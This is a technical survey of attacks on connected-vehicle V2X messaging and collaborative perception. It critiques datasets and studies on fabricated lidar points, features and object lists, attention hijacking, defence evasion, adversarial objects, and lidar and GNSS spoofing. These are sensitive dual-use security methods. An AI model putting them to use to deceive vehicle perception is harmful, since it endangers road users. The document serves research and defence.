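Much of the research on false state messages can't show whether they cause harm, because the simulated receivers don't do anything with them. The standard dataset, *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018), is an example. It comes from 225 simulations of 100 seconds each on a model of traffic in Luxembourg, with between 35 and 519 vehicles. Each vehicle had a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being an attacker. Every attacker falsified its position using one of five methods. For example, some reported a fixed point or random points, while others drove normally for a time and then reported that they had stopped.

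The receivers only recorded incoming messages. Van der Heijden and his co-authors designed the data for comparing methods of detecting false messages, and describe the process as "fundamentally non-interactive". No simulated car brakes or swerves because of a message, so the dataset contains no measure of harm. Some of the false positions would also be unlikely to cause harm. One method shifts the car's reported position by a constant distance of about 290 metres, which would often put it off the road or too far away to matter.

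*VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) added realistic sensor errors and more attacks, including false speeds, delays, replay, flooding and Sybil attacks. Attackers make up 30% of vehicles in all of these simulations, according to VeReMi's website, and the receivers again only store messages. A third version, NextGen, appeared in 2026 with 15 attacks, including feigned braking. According to the website, 20% of its vehicles are attackers, and its developers inserted the attacks into recorded messages after the simulation had finished, so traffic could not respond to them.

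Such high shares provide plenty of examples for training detection software, but they are poor forecasts of how common attackers will be on real roads. In VeReMi's busiest runs, a 30% share is about 150 attackers in one part of a city, far more than anyone altering cars one at a time could manage. Khan and colleagues also criticise the extended dataset because its attackers follow set patterns instead of adapting as a sophisticated attacker would. In their own position-spoofing data, about 1.3% of the entries are malicious.

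VASP goes further by giving receivers two applications that attackers can target, with two attacks on the emergency brake warning and six on the intersection assistant. Users can set the share of attackers, as Feng and colleagues note, and can make them send false messages only intermittently, which is harder to detect than sending them constantly. Ansari and colleagues evaluated how well detectors recognised the attacks, and their best detectors performed well on 37 of the 68. They did not report how many warnings the attacks triggered or whether any vehicles crashed, so their risk ratings remain expert judgements.

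### Simulations in which cars obey

In two small studies, receivers acted on the false data, which caused delays. *Simulating Malicious Attacks on VANETs for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Cybersecurity* (Iqbal, Ball and colleagues, 2022) used the simulator Eclipse MOSAIC to model two selfish drivers. Each scenario had five vehicles, including the attacker's.

In one scenario, the leading car broadcast a false accident warning after 30 seconds. The other four cars accepted it without checking it against anything else and took a different route. The leading car arrived after about 240 seconds and the others after about 340, so the false warning delayed each of them by roughly 100 seconds.

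In the other scenario, four cars were programmed to stop when an emergency vehicle came within 100 metres. One of the four drivers recorded the emergency vehicle's messages and retransmitted them, so the three cars in front stopped and let the attacker through. The three arrived late, but the attack caused only part of their delay because they would have had to stop for the real emergency vehicle anyway. A receiver with the usual safeguards could also have rejected the messages. An exact copy contains an old timestamp unless the attacker retransmits it almost at once, and even then it gives the emergency vehicle's real position. If the attacker had signed a new message instead, an ordinary car's certificate would not have included the permission for emergency vehicles.

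*The Impact of Spoofing Attacks in Connected Autonomous Vehicles under Traffic Congestion* (Tzoannos, Kosmanos and colleagues, 2024) studied a platoon, a line of cars that keep short gaps by using one another's transmitted speed. A single attacker at the front drove normally while reporting a speed close to zero, and the car behind it copied the reported speed. Because the road had one lane in each direction, the rest of the platoon queued behind that second car for about 75 seconds, until they reached a junction and could take another route. Traffic densities ranged from 10 to 25 vehicles per kilometre.

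Tzoannos and his co-authors measured harm as a rise in the coefficient of variation of speed (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which they treat as an early sign of crash risk. They report a 12.1% rise, but their own table shows the coefficient increasing from about 23 to about 191, roughly eightfold. Neither figure is strong evidence about crashes. A queue raises the coefficient by lowering the average speed, even if every car in the queue is standing safely. The cars also followed a driving model that rules out collisions, so the simulation could not have produced one. Although every car had forward-facing radar, the victim slowed to a crawl while the car ahead was pulling away. The study is better evidence that one car can block a single-lane road by blindly copying a reported speed.

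Gaber and colleagues allowed cars to collide in their simulations. They simulated one hour of traffic without an attack, one hour for each of nine groups of attacks, and one hour with the groups combined. They counted the collisions in which at least one car was acting on a false message.

| Attack group | Collisions | Collisions with a car acting on a false message |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 |
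| Speed | 105 | 17 |
| False identities and ghost vehicles | 76 | 7 |
| Heading | 75 | 0 |
| Position | 74 | 1 |
| Vehicle size | 66 | 0 |
| All groups combined | 66 | 7 |
| Flooding | 65 | 0 |
| Acceleration | 62 | 3 |
| Replay | 61 | 0 |
| Attacks on safety applications | 60 | 1 |

Only the result for speed stands out. The other collision totals lie between 60 and 76, and with one run per group, differences of that size could easily be chance. False headings, for example, raised the total by nine, but none of the collisions in that run involved a car acting on a false message. Near misses, in which two vehicles were less than 1.5 seconds from colliding, rose from 794 without an attack to 861 with false vehicle sizes and 859 in the combined run, although all three runs had 66 collisions.

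The baseline of 66 collisions in an hour among 1,870 vehicles is also far higher than any real city would see. This may be partly because Gaber and his co-authors switched off the simulator's safe-speed check whenever a car was following a command from one of its V2X applications. They also disabled message security, although an insider's messages would have passed the signature check anyway.

In one crash from the speed run, a stationary car reported that it was travelling at 46 metres per second (166 km/h). The car behind it, which was barely moving, accepted the report, accelerated, and hit the stationary car two seconds later at about 24 km/h. A car with working radar or a camera would have detected the stationary car with its own sensors, and ordinary automatic emergency braking might well have prevented the collision.

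## Fabricated perception data from a participating vehicle

State messages describe only their sender, so an attacker who wants to create a ghost vehicle needs a certificate for it. Perception data describes objects around the sender, so an insider with a single enrolled car can add an object to the receiver's picture of the road, remove one or shift one. A ghost lorry might appear in an empty lane, a real cyclist might vanish, or a parked car might seem to stick out half a metre further than it does.

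### The attack as a formula

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, describe the attack with a formula that covers raw, feature-level and object-level sharing. Without an attack, the receiver's picture at one moment is:

y = g(f(V), f(A), f(X1), …, f(XN))

V is the receiver's own lidar data, A is the lidar data from the attacker's car, and X1 to XN are the data from the honest vehicles nearby. Each car applies the function f to its data before transmitting. The receiver then applies the function g, which combines the contributions and finishes detecting objects. The result, y, is a set of boxes around objects, each with a confidence score.

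The attacker adds a change, δ, to their own car's contribution:

y′ = g(f(V), f(A) + δ, f(X1), …, f(XN))

Only one term is different. The attacker cannot alter the receiver's software or the honest cars' messages, so δ alone has to produce the whole effect, and it must still have that effect after g is applied. δ is a change to lidar points in raw sharing, to the neural network's intermediate values in feature-level sharing, and to the finished list of objects in object-level sharing.

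The attacker looks for the δ that maximises a score, I(y′), within a set of limits, C(δ). The score measures how closely the receiver's picture matches the one the attacker wants. For a ghost car, it rises with the confidence of any box that overlaps the chosen spot, weighted by the amount of overlap. For a removal, it rises as that confidence falls.

The limits differ between studies, and they largely determine how realistic an attack is. The false data must have the right format and values in the normal range, or a trivial check would catch it. Some studies also cap the size of δ or confine it to a small patch of the map. The attacker also has limited time. A typical lidar completes a sweep every 100 milliseconds, and the receiver combines everyone's data from the same sweep. The attacker can't wait for the honest cars' data from that sweep and still send its own in time, so a realistic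 attacker has to calculate δ from earlier data and predict how the scene will have moved.

### What the attacker has to falsify

An attacker can add a fake object to an object list without any calculation, by writing in a box with a position, a size and a high confidence score. Removing a real object from the receiver's picture is much harder, because the receiver merges several lists and keeps any object that an honest car reports. Leaving a cyclist off one list has no effect unless the attacker's car was the only one that could see the cyclist.

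Shifting an object's reported position may be easy, because fusion software commonly keeps the most confident of several overlapping boxes and deletes the others. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) point out in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* that a displaced box can therefore override the correct one. They call attacks on object lists trivial and did not test them. A receiver that gave priority to its own sensors would be harder to mislead about objects it can see.

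Forged raw lidar points have to look physically plausible. A lidar sends out beams at fixed angles, and each beam should return a point from the first solid surface it meets, leaving a shadow with no points behind that surface. Points in the shadow, or more points than the sensor could have produced, would reveal the forgery. An attacker who wants to add a fake car therefore has to simulate where the beams would have landed if the car had been there.

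Removing an object from raw data is less intuitive, because deleting its points from one car's data leaves the honest cars' points in the combined set. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues replaced an object's points with bare ground, the receiver failed to detect the object in only 5% of cases. Their successful version instead adds points, surrounding the object with a shape that the detector does not recognise as a vehicle and that obscures the honest cars' points.

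False features don't have to be consistent with the geometry of laser beams, because nobody can read a physical scene directly from them. But the receiver combines them with honest features from the same place, and their effect depends on how it does so. Suppose each cell of the shared grid holds a single number, and for one cell two honest vehicles send 1 and the attacker sends 10. Averaging the three values gives 4, while taking the maximum gives 10.

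| Rule for combining the values | Result |
|---|---|
| Average | 4 |
| Maximum | 10 |
| Median | 1 |

Averaging dilutes the false value, and more honest vehicles dilute it further. With 49 honest vehicles and one attacker, the average would be 1.18. If the receiver takes the maximum, one sender determines the result however many honest vehicles there are. The median excludes the attacker's value, but it would also exclude an accurate value from the only car able to see a pedestrian. If two cars with a blocked view send 1 and a third car with a clear view sends 10, the median is still 1. An attacker sending 10 would produce the same three values, so no rule that uses only these values can distinguish a false report from an accurate one that only one car could make.

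Real feature maps hold dozens of numbers per cell, and a trained network usually combines the maps, but data from honest vehicles still makes the attack difficult. Zhang, Zhang and Mao found that an attacker who sends realistic features of a car in a slightly wrong place rarely shifts the detected box, because honest vehicles send features of similar strength for the true position, and these outweigh the false ones. Amplifying the false features makes the attack more effective up to a point, beyond which the detector starts to produce distorted boxes.

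### From scattered errors to chosen targets

James Tu and co-authors published the first attack on feature-level sharing in 2021. Their attacker aimed to cause as many errors as possible anywhere in the receiving vehicle's view of its surroundings. They assumed the attacker could use data from every vehicle at the same instant, which a real attacker would not have in time.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues reran this attack with the same unrealistic access to data. The attack created an average of 56 false objects in each lidar frame and hid between three and four real ones, and the detector's average precision fell to nearly 1%. Many of the false vehicles were off the road or facing the wrong way for their lane, so a person or a simple program could easily tell that something was wrong. The attack was also poor at producing specific errors, adding an object at a chosen place in only 22% of cases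 and removing a chosen object in only 14%.

In the same researchers' own attacks, the attacker had to choose a target and meet the time limit. The attacker's software works on one lidar frame while the next is being recorded, then moves the result to where the target should be by then. Forging features this way took an average of 89 milliseconds on a computer installed in a car, just within the 100 available. That left time for only one round of optimisation per frame. One round alone sharply reduced the success rate, so the software starts from a rough forgery prepared in advance and carries improvements over from frame to frame.

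The test dataset, Adv-OPV2V, comes from driving scenes made with the simulators CARLA and SUMO. It contains 300 scenarios for adding an object and 300 for removing one. Each scenario lasts ten frames and has three to five connected vehicles, including the attacker's. The target is always within 30 metres of the receiver.

| What the attacker falsifies | Success in adding an object | Average IoU of the added object with the intended box | Success in removing an object |
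|---|---|---|---|
| Object list | 98.7% | 0.96 | 0.3% |
| Raw points | 86.0% | 0.55 | 87.3% |
| Features | 90.0% | 0.46 | 99.3% |
| Features, 2021 method | 21.7% | 0.01 | 14.0% |

The success rate for removing objects uses a much stricter standard than the rate for adding them. A removal counts only if no detected box overlaps the real object, while an added object counts if the detected box overlaps the intended one at all. For a car-sized box, an IoU of 0.46 corresponds to an error of about 1.5 metres along the car's length. That might not matter for a ghost in the middle of a lane, but it would if the attacker needed the ghost to block one lane and leave the next one free.

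The difference in removal rates is the most informative result. In object-level sharing, one honest report is enough to keep an object in the merged list, whereas in feature-level sharing the attacker's numbers mix with the honest ones before the receiver has detected anything. The choice of what to share therefore affects which attacks are possible, as well as accuracy and bandwidth. In the same study, removal was also hard against FPV-RCNN, a feature-sharing design with a second stage that combines proposed boxes, much as object-level sharing does.

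Small errors in the cars' positions and timing had little effect on the attacks. Randomly dropping 10% of the shared data lowered success rates by 10 to 20%, but they stayed above 60%. Adding a second attacker increased success by only about 5% for raw points and 2% for features, so the attack does not depend on controlling several cars. Attacks on raw points were more successful when the attacker was close to the target and could alter more points, and when honest vehicles were far away and contributed fewer.

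The same study tested the attacks on data from real vehicles. The researchers drove three Lincoln cars, equipped with lidar, satellite positioning and V2X radio, around Mcity, a mock town for testing vehicles. They recorded eight scenarios and later emulated the data sharing and the attacks on the recordings, so no car received false data while it was driving. In one scenario, the feature attack put a false obstacle directly in front of the receiver in 92% of frames. The raw-point attack could not do this because the attacker's car was more than 30 metres away, but it produced a moving ghost vehicle on a crossing path in 76% of frames. In a second scenario, the feature attack hid an approaching car in 96% of frames, while the raw-point attack hid it for the first 45 frames and failed in the last five. Two detailed cases are too few to give a success rate for real roads, but they show that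 the method works on the noisier output of real sensors.

### Taking over the receiver's attention

Many newer feature-sharing systems use attention, a learned form of weighted averaging. For each cell of the grid, the receiver's network compares its own features with those from every other car and gives more weight to the ones that seem most relevant. This lets a car with a clear view count for more than a car behind a lorry, but the data a car sends also influences how much weight that car gets.

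Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025), in *From Threat to Trust*, built an attack called SOMBRA on this weakness. Its false features are designed both to hide an object and to attract the receiver's attention. The weights for each cell add up to 1, so a larger share for the attacker leaves less for everyone else, including the receiver's own sensors. If all N vehicles would otherwise have equal weight, and the attacker raises their car's relevance score by Δ, its weight can rise from 1/N to:

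e^Δ / (e^Δ + N − 1)

With three vehicles and a Δ of 3, the attacker's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.91. In the example with the values 1, 1 and 10, the combined value would be about 9.2 instead of 4. With 50 vehicles, the same Δ gives a weight of 0.29, but doubling Δ to 6 raises it to 0.89. Extra honest vehicles therefore offer limited protection, because their influence grows in proportion to their number while the attacker's grows exponentially with Δ.

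SOMBRA also requires the attacker to receive less data. It uses only the receiver's features from the previous frame, while earlier attacks used data from every car sharing with the receiver. On a real road, some of those cars might be outside the attacker's radio range.

The researchers tested SOMBRA on four published fusion models, with two to five connected vehicles. They used OPV2V, the simulated dataset from which Adv-OPV2V was made. In each frame, they picked one object at random to attack. An attack succeeded if no detected box overlapped that object and the frame had no more than two false detections, roughly the normal number. They also compared SOMBRA with the optimisation target that earlier attacks used.

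| Fusion model | SOMBRA, object in the receiver's view | SOMBRA, object hidden from the receiver | Earlier method, object in view | AP under SOMBRA, object in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 99.6% | 98.8% | 15.3% | 0.90 |
| CoAlign | 99.1% | 98.4% | 1.1% | 0.89 |
| Where2comm | 78.2% | 77.8% | 2.6% | 0.20 |
| V2VAM | 97.4% | 97.2% | 99.8% | 0.81 |

The paper's headline figure of 99% holds for AttFusion and CoAlign. Against Where2comm, the attack succeeded less often and also degraded detection of other objects, cutting average precision from 0.91 to 0.20, so it was hardly stealthy. Against V2VAM, the earlier method hid visible objects slightly more often than the new one, but it also destroyed nearly all the detector's accuracy. The earlier method's low scores don't contradict the 99.3% that Zhang, Jin and colleagues reported for removal, because in the newer test the attacker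 could not receive data from the other honest cars, and a removal that created several false objects counted as a failure.

The results for objects in view are more worrying, because the attack removed these objects from the combined picture even though the receiver's own lidar had an unobstructed view of them. A car that used only the combined picture could therefore be worse off than a car with no V2X. A designer could avoid this by also running a detector on the car's own data and keeping the objects it finds, but that would not help with objects the car can't see.

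Wang, Muller and colleagues also simulated a traffic jam at a junction with 50 connected vehicles, and had the attacker try to remove every object at once. With CoAlign or V2VAM, the receiver detected nothing in any frame. AttFusion lost 99% of its objects and Where2comm lost 71%. Even without an attack, these two missed 40% and 25% of objects, because the contributions of so many vehicles diluted one another. V2VAM missed less than 2% without an attack. Its design includes a step that takes the maximum across vehicles, which keeps a strong genuine signal from being averaged away but does the same for a strong false one.

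### Attacks that try to look honest

An attack that fills the road with false objects is easy to notice. *Pretend Benign* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack whose sender is meant to pass for an honest participant. According to *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker compares the detector's confidence at each location using the receiver's data alone, the attacker's data alone and the two combined. The attacker then concentrates errors where the receiver is unsure and keeps the features elsewhere similar to honest ones. This requires white-box access to the model and some information from the receiver, such as its shared features.

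According to the supplement to *Pretend Benign*, the attack cut average precision on V2V4Real, a dataset recorded on real roads, from 0.68 to 0.24 when a detection needed an IoU of only 0.3 to count. Three older attacks reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, however, the older attacks cut average precision from 0.55 to 0.12 or less. They seem to have left many boxes in roughly the right place but badly fitted, so they look much weaker at the lower threshold.

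V2V4Real involves only two connected cars, as Wang, Muller and colleagues note. One was the receiver and the other the attacker, so no honest third car could contradict the false data. Average precision also can't show whether the attack affected an object that mattered to the driver. Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that the attack trades impact for stealth. The areas a car's sensors cover poorly tend to be far away or several lanes over, and in the example they examined, the nearest error was more than 20 metres from the receiver.

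In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) also looked for places where a false object would go unchallenged, but they considered what all the cars could see. Their attacker uses the data that cars share to work out which areas each one sees as free, occupied or unknown. A neural network then predicts where and when the group will be least able to contradict a false report. The researchers call this the MVIG attack, after the "mutual view information graph" that represents how far the cars' views agree.

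The tests used Adv-OPV2V, again with three to five vehicles. Without any defence, the attack added objects in 94.3% of cases and removed them in 96.8%. The earlier attack by Zhang, Jin and colleagues scored 92.4% and 98.0% in the same tests, so the new one was no better overall at adding or removing objects, but it was better at avoiding detection. One defence has cars exchange maps of free and occupied space and look for contradictions, and its success against added objects fell from 83.5% to 32.0%. The paper's headline figure of 62% is this drop of 51.5 percentage points expressed as a relative reduction.

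The advantage was much smaller for removed objects, where the same defence still caught 78.2% of attacks, down from 90.1%. A real object leaves evidence in every honest car's data, so the attacker can't choose a place that nobody is watching. Three other defences had caught only about 12 to 21% of the earlier targeted attacks, and their detection rates changed little under the new attack, so the result is mainly evidence against one defence. However, the maps that help honest cars check one another also show an insider which areas nobody is watching.

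Zhang, Zhang and Mao instead attacked objects in plain view, but shifted their apparent positions only slightly. They trained a small network to produce the shift directly. Removing a car from one place and adding it a metre away does not work well, because the two bounding boxes overlap and the changes conflict. The network needs only the attacker's own features and the positions of the other vehicles, and the whole attack takes 36 milliseconds per frame on a server.

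The tests used 300 simulated cases from OPV2V, each with two to five vehicles, and 200 cases from V2X-Real, which was recorded with real vehicles and roadside sensors. In each case, the attack aimed to shift a detected box by between half a metre and two metres, and it succeeded if the box had an IoU above 0.5 with the intended position. Success rates were 75%, 94% and 93% for three fusion models on the simulated data, and 76% for the one model tested on real data. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, they ranged from 34% to 57%. The success rate of over 90% in the paper's summary counts any movement of the box towards the intended position, and by that measure the rate on the real data was 85.5%. How much a half-metre error matters depends on the software that tracks objects and plans the car's path.

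### Would the attacker know the model?

Nearly all the feature attacks assume white-box access, because the attacker's software uses the model's parameters to calculate which feature changes would produce the desired error.

The case for this assumption is that cars need compatible networks to share features, and giving them all the same model is the simplest way to ensure this. Tao, Hu and colleagues expect manufacturers or service providers to train models centrally and distribute them to every participating car. Anyone who controls one of those cars then has a copy of the receiver's model. Wang, Muller and colleagues add that an attacker might get a model from a car's hardware, a software update, a diagnostic port or a leak at a supplier. They also defend assuming white-box access as standard practice for assessing the worst case.

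These arguments are strongest for a fleet from one manufacturer, since rival manufacturers would probably use different networks, sensors and training data. Even within one fleet, an attacker whose car contains a copy of the model may not be able to read it. The manufacturer could keep the parameters in protected hardware, which would make them harder to extract, though such hardware has had weaknesses. Zhang, Zhang and Mao acknowledge that they tested open-source academic models, and that closed industrial systems may include undisclosed defences.

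An attacker who lacks the receiver's model might still succeed with a transfer attack, which is developed on a different model. Wang, Muller and colleagues tested every combination of their four fusion models, aiming to make the receiver detect nothing. Attacks developed on AttFusion, CoAlign or V2VAM succeeded in more than 99% of frames against each of the other models. Attacks developed on Where2comm succeeded in only 52 to 53% of frames against the other models, but they did little better against Where2comm itself, at 55%.

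These high figures probably overstate how well attacks would transfer between manufacturers. The four models came with publicly released parameters, and the researchers ran them all on the same simulated dataset. The models combine features differently, but they are much more alike than two competing companies' products are likely to be.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao ran a harder test with HEAL, a system that lets cars with different kinds of network share features by translating them into a common form. They trained their pose-shift attack on one type of network and used it against a receiver with another. It succeeded in 87.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% when both cars had the same type. They conclude that the attack exploits the position of the object and does not depend on details of the network, and that HEAL passes on the false position as accurately as it would a true one. The two figures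 come from different receiving networks, and the one in the mixed test may rely more on what other cars send, so the results don't show that attackers do better when they don't know the receiver's model.

Results from two later studies are more mixed. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) extends Pretend Benign to an attacker who does not have the receiver's model and cannot test attacks on it. It reports that the attacks transferred between different perception models on V2V4Real and two other datasets. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) looked at mixed fleets and several methods of translating features. When the attacker did not know which translator the receiver used, attacks transferred well through HEAL and the similar system STAMP, but failed against CodeFilling.

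CodeFilling uses a discrete codebook, a fixed table of standard feature patterns. A car sends references to table entries instead of the features themselves, so a small, carefully calculated change is likely to disappear when the software rounds the features to the nearest entry. The result is good evidence that a mixed fleet can resist transfer attacks, but the protection seems to come from the codebook, not the variety of models. The result also assumes that the attacker doesn't know the translator, but an insider's car would normally contain it because cars that share features need a common format.

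White-box access is therefore a reasonable assumption for a fleet that shares one model but a doubtful one for a mixed fleet, where the outcome depends on how the cars translate one another's features. Model access matters much less for the other levels of sharing. In tests by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, adding an object to raw points required no access to the model, and removing one required only the ability to run it and see the results. The standardised perception messages carry object lists, which can be falsified without a model. An insider could therefore add a ghost without knowing anything about machine learning, but would find it very hard to hide a real object that an honest car had reported.

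## Honest vehicles that pass on false sensor readings

An honest car can also send false data, if an indirect attacker has deceived its sensors. In the formula for fabrication, the attacker adds a change to the data after the car has processed it. An indirect attacker changes what the sensors measure, so the change, ε, enters one step sooner:

y′ = g(f(V), f(D + ε), f(X1), …, f(XN))

D is the deceived car's sensor data, and f is everything its software does before transmitting. Because the attacker hasn't compromised that software, it can still keep false data from being sent. For example, it computes ETSI's quality score correctly. A false detection that flickers for a few frames would score badly for tracking time and consistency, so the car might never report it, but it would probably report a steady one.

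Ordinary sensor error has the same form, except that nobody chooses ε. A message that places a lorry two metres from its true position looks the same whether a reflection or an attacker caused the error. However, an attacker can choose where and when the error occurs and keep it going.

According to Ansari and colleagues, a car's V2X module treats its sensor data as trustworthy. They consider this a strong assumption, because researchers have demonstrated attacks on automotive radar, lidar and cameras. They suggest that cars check whether their own detections have a plausible location and motion before sending them.

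### Deceptive objects

A car's detector can fail to recognise an object that an attacker has left by the road or is driving along it. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) describes a test with a full-size Audi covered in printed camouflage. Six cameras, arranged as on a research car, recorded the Audi from 150 combinations of angle and distance, and the researchers made matching recordings of it in normal paint. The cameras stood in for a single vehicle, so the test covers what one car detects, but not how that car's output would affect its neighbours.

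Most research covers only the effect on the deceived vehicle. Zhang, Jin and colleagues list physical objects and lidar interference as attacks on single vehicles, and Zhang, Zhang and Mao write that such attacks "do not exploit the collaborative channel". Very few studies measure whether one car's detection error persists after its data is combined with data from honest neighbours, although this is the case closest to an adversarial input spreading from car to car.

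Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*. Their main aim was to make other cars distrust an honest one. They designed objects that a lidar detector misses from directly behind but recognises from the side. The most effective was a car with a reshaped rear. They placed it in 430 simulated scenes from OPV2V, each with two to five connected vehicles. The reshaped car was within 40 metres of the car they wanted to deceive, and at least one other connected vehicle could also see it.

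| Measurement | Ordinary car | Car with reshaped rear |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived car misses it, using its own lidar | 9.2% | 90.8% |
| Deceived car misses it after merging object lists | 3.2% | 24.4% |
| Neighbours detect it, using the deceived car's features | 88.0% | 68.9% |
| Neighbours detect it, without the deceived car's features | 86.2% | 75.7% |

Sharing object lists undid most of the damage, but the deceived car still missed the object much more often than it missed an ordinary car.

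The feature-sharing results, from the AttFusion model, do show an error spreading. Sharing the deceived car's features lowered its neighbours' detection rate by almost 7 percentage points, whereas sharing had raised the rate by about 2 points when the object was an ordinary car. But the reshaped car was also harder for the neighbours to detect, and their rate was about 10 points lower than normal even without the deceived car's data, so the object itself caused more of the harm than the sharing did.

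The effect also varied with the model and the data. With Where2comm, the deceived car's features lowered the neighbours' results by 8.5 points in the simulated scenes but by only about 1 point on V2X-Real, where the researchers inserted the object into lidar recordings from real vehicles. With AttFusion, the drop on V2X-Real was 10 points, but the same car's features lowered results by 4 points even when the object was ordinary.

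These figures are for hidden objects. No comparable measurement seems to exist for a ghost object that one deceived car detects and then shares. Merging object lists would probably correct a missed detection more easily than it would remove a ghost, since one report can be enough to keep an object.

It is also unclear how well the objects would work on a real road. Liu and colleagues assumed that the object's designer has white-box access to the detector. They built full-size prototypes of two simpler designs and recorded them with a real lidar on a closed road, with everything stationary. A detector missed both prototypes when the lidar viewed them from behind but found both from the side. They built their most effective design, the reshaped car, only as a 1:35 model, and no cars exchanged data during the physical tests.

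### Interference with a sensor

A lidar measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses. An attacker who sends it false returns can make it register points where there is nothing, so the car may detect an object that doesn't exist. The false points can also hide a real object behind them.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. They found that lidar interference works on some hardware, but the attacker can inject only a limited number of points within a narrow angle, and newer lidars include countermeasures. Creating a ghost, or false object, less than 5 metres from a modern sensor remains difficult. They consider a moving ghost at medium range more feasible, if the attacker can sustain it over many frames. Such a ghost would also be more likely to pass the quality filter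 and enter the car's perception messages. Their review covers only single vehicles and excludes attacks on the network between them, so it does not examine how the ghost could affect other cars.

Neighbouring cars can help detect lidar spoofing. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that the equipment demonstrated so far can target only one lidar at a time, so the false points won't appear in other cars' scans. A deceptive object, however, may fool several lidars at once. In their CARLA simulation, a car compared its raw scan with its neighbours' and correctly identified ghosts, hidden objects and deceptive objects. They assumed that at most one attack happens at a time and that cars share raw points, although the standards do not provide for sharing them.

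Some self-driving cars locate themselves by matching lidar scans against a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents lidar interference that disrupts this matching. An attack on a sensor that detects objects can therefore also give the car a false position, which affects everything it reports.

### False satellite positions

In *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications*, Jiménez, Arquero-Gallego and colleagues (2026) tested false satellite navigation (GNSS) signals on commercial V2X equipment. They transmitted counterfeit GPS signals to a car's V2X unit, which calculated its position from them and broadcast state messages describing false journeys through Madrid at 90, 145 and 200 km/h. A roadside unit received and displayed the data.

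Neither unit flagged anything wrong, although the reported acceleration reached almost 20 metres per second squared, about twice what an ordinary car can manage under hard braking. A simple limit on acceleration would have caught these messages, but it would be less likely to catch an attacker who changed the position more gradually.

This is good evidence for premise 1, because someone without credentials got a genuine unit to send false data that another unit accepted. The experiment had no receiving car, so it gives no evidence on premises 2 and 3. It also used only state messages.

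#### Why one wrong position moves every object

In a perception message, a false position also moves everything else the car reports, because the receiver places each object on the map with this calculation:

object's position = sender's position + R(heading) × measured offset

R(heading) rotates the offset from the sender's axes to those of the map. If the sender reports its position 3 metres too far to the left, every cyclist, parked car and pedestrian on its list also shifts 3 metres to the left, which is most of a lane's width. The sender's lidar may be working perfectly, so each object can still have a high quality score.

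An error in the sender's heading rotates the reported positions of all objects around the sender, so the positions of distant objects shift further. The shift is roughly the object's distance multiplied by the error in radians. An error of 1 degree shifts the position of an object 10 metres away by 0.17 metres, one 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres, and one 100 metres away by 1.7 metres.

Because the objects shift together, a receiver that sees several of them with its own sensors could estimate the shift and correct it. It could not do so if it saw none of them.

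Many such shifts would be within the normal range of satellite error. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) reports tests in which honest position errors for autonomous vehicles and smartphones were mostly between 3 and 10 metres. The researchers counted a position as attacked only if it was more than 10 metres out. Cars that combine satellite data with other sensors can measure their position much more accurately, but a receiver has no simple threshold that separates honest errors from false positions.

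#### AdvGPS

In *AdvGPS*, presented at the robotics conference ICRA, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) studied how much harm carefully chosen position errors could do if they were no larger than ordinary ones. Their method could change each neighbouring car's horizontal coordinates by up to 1.118 metres, its height by up to 1.395 metres and its orientation by up to 0.141 degrees. These limits match average errors that other researchers had measured on a real positioning system.

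The attack searches within those limits for the errors that most disrupt detection. It was developed on one detector and tested on five fusion models that the attacker had not seen, using 594 frames from OPV2V. The table gives average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5. A car using only its own lidar scored 0.557.

| Fusion model | Accurate positions | Random errors within the same limits | AdvGPS |
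|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.918 | 0.669 | 0.499 |
| F-Cooper | 0.898 | 0.538 | 0.298 |
| V2VAM | 0.920 | 0.584 | 0.433 |
| V2X-ViT | 0.928 | 0.597 | 0.434 |
| CoBEVT | 0.904 | 0.577 | 0.403 |

AdvGPS made every model perform worse with sharing than without it. Random errors of the same size produced about 60 to 70% of that drop in performance, and with F-Cooper they were enough to make sharing slightly worse than not sharing. The models are vulnerable mostly because they are sensitive to imprecise positions, which an attacker can exploit further.

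Some of the lost precision may also matter less than it appears, because a car-sized box moved 1.1 metres sideways has an IoU of about 0.28 with the true position, so it counts as a miss. Orientation had much less effect than position because an orientation error of 0.141 degrees moves an object 50 metres away by only 12 centimetres.

Li and colleagues changed the positions in the data rather than transmitting false signals, and reproducing the attack by radio would be very hard. The method calculates the errors from the cars' lidar data and the true locations of the objects, neither of which a roadside attacker would have. It also gives each neighbouring car its own error, accurate to well under a metre. A single transmitter could not do this, because all receivers that lock on to the same false signal calculate roughly the same position. AdvGPS is better understood as a worst case for ordinary-sized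 errors than as a demonstration of satellite spoofing.

### Ghost vehicles without an attacker

Errors by honest vehicles can also create ghosts. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve*, simulated object-level sharing without an attacker on a 5-kilometre, four-lane motorway with 60 vehicles per kilometre, half of them connected. Each connected car had five sensors with a range of 200 metres and reported every object it detected ten times a second. The researchers ran more than 1,000 ten-second simulations.

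The ghost vehicles came from association, the step in which the receiver's software decides which reports describe the same vehicle. On average, 3.4 connected cars detected each vehicle. If their reports put it in places far enough apart, the software recorded one or more extra vehicles that did not exist.

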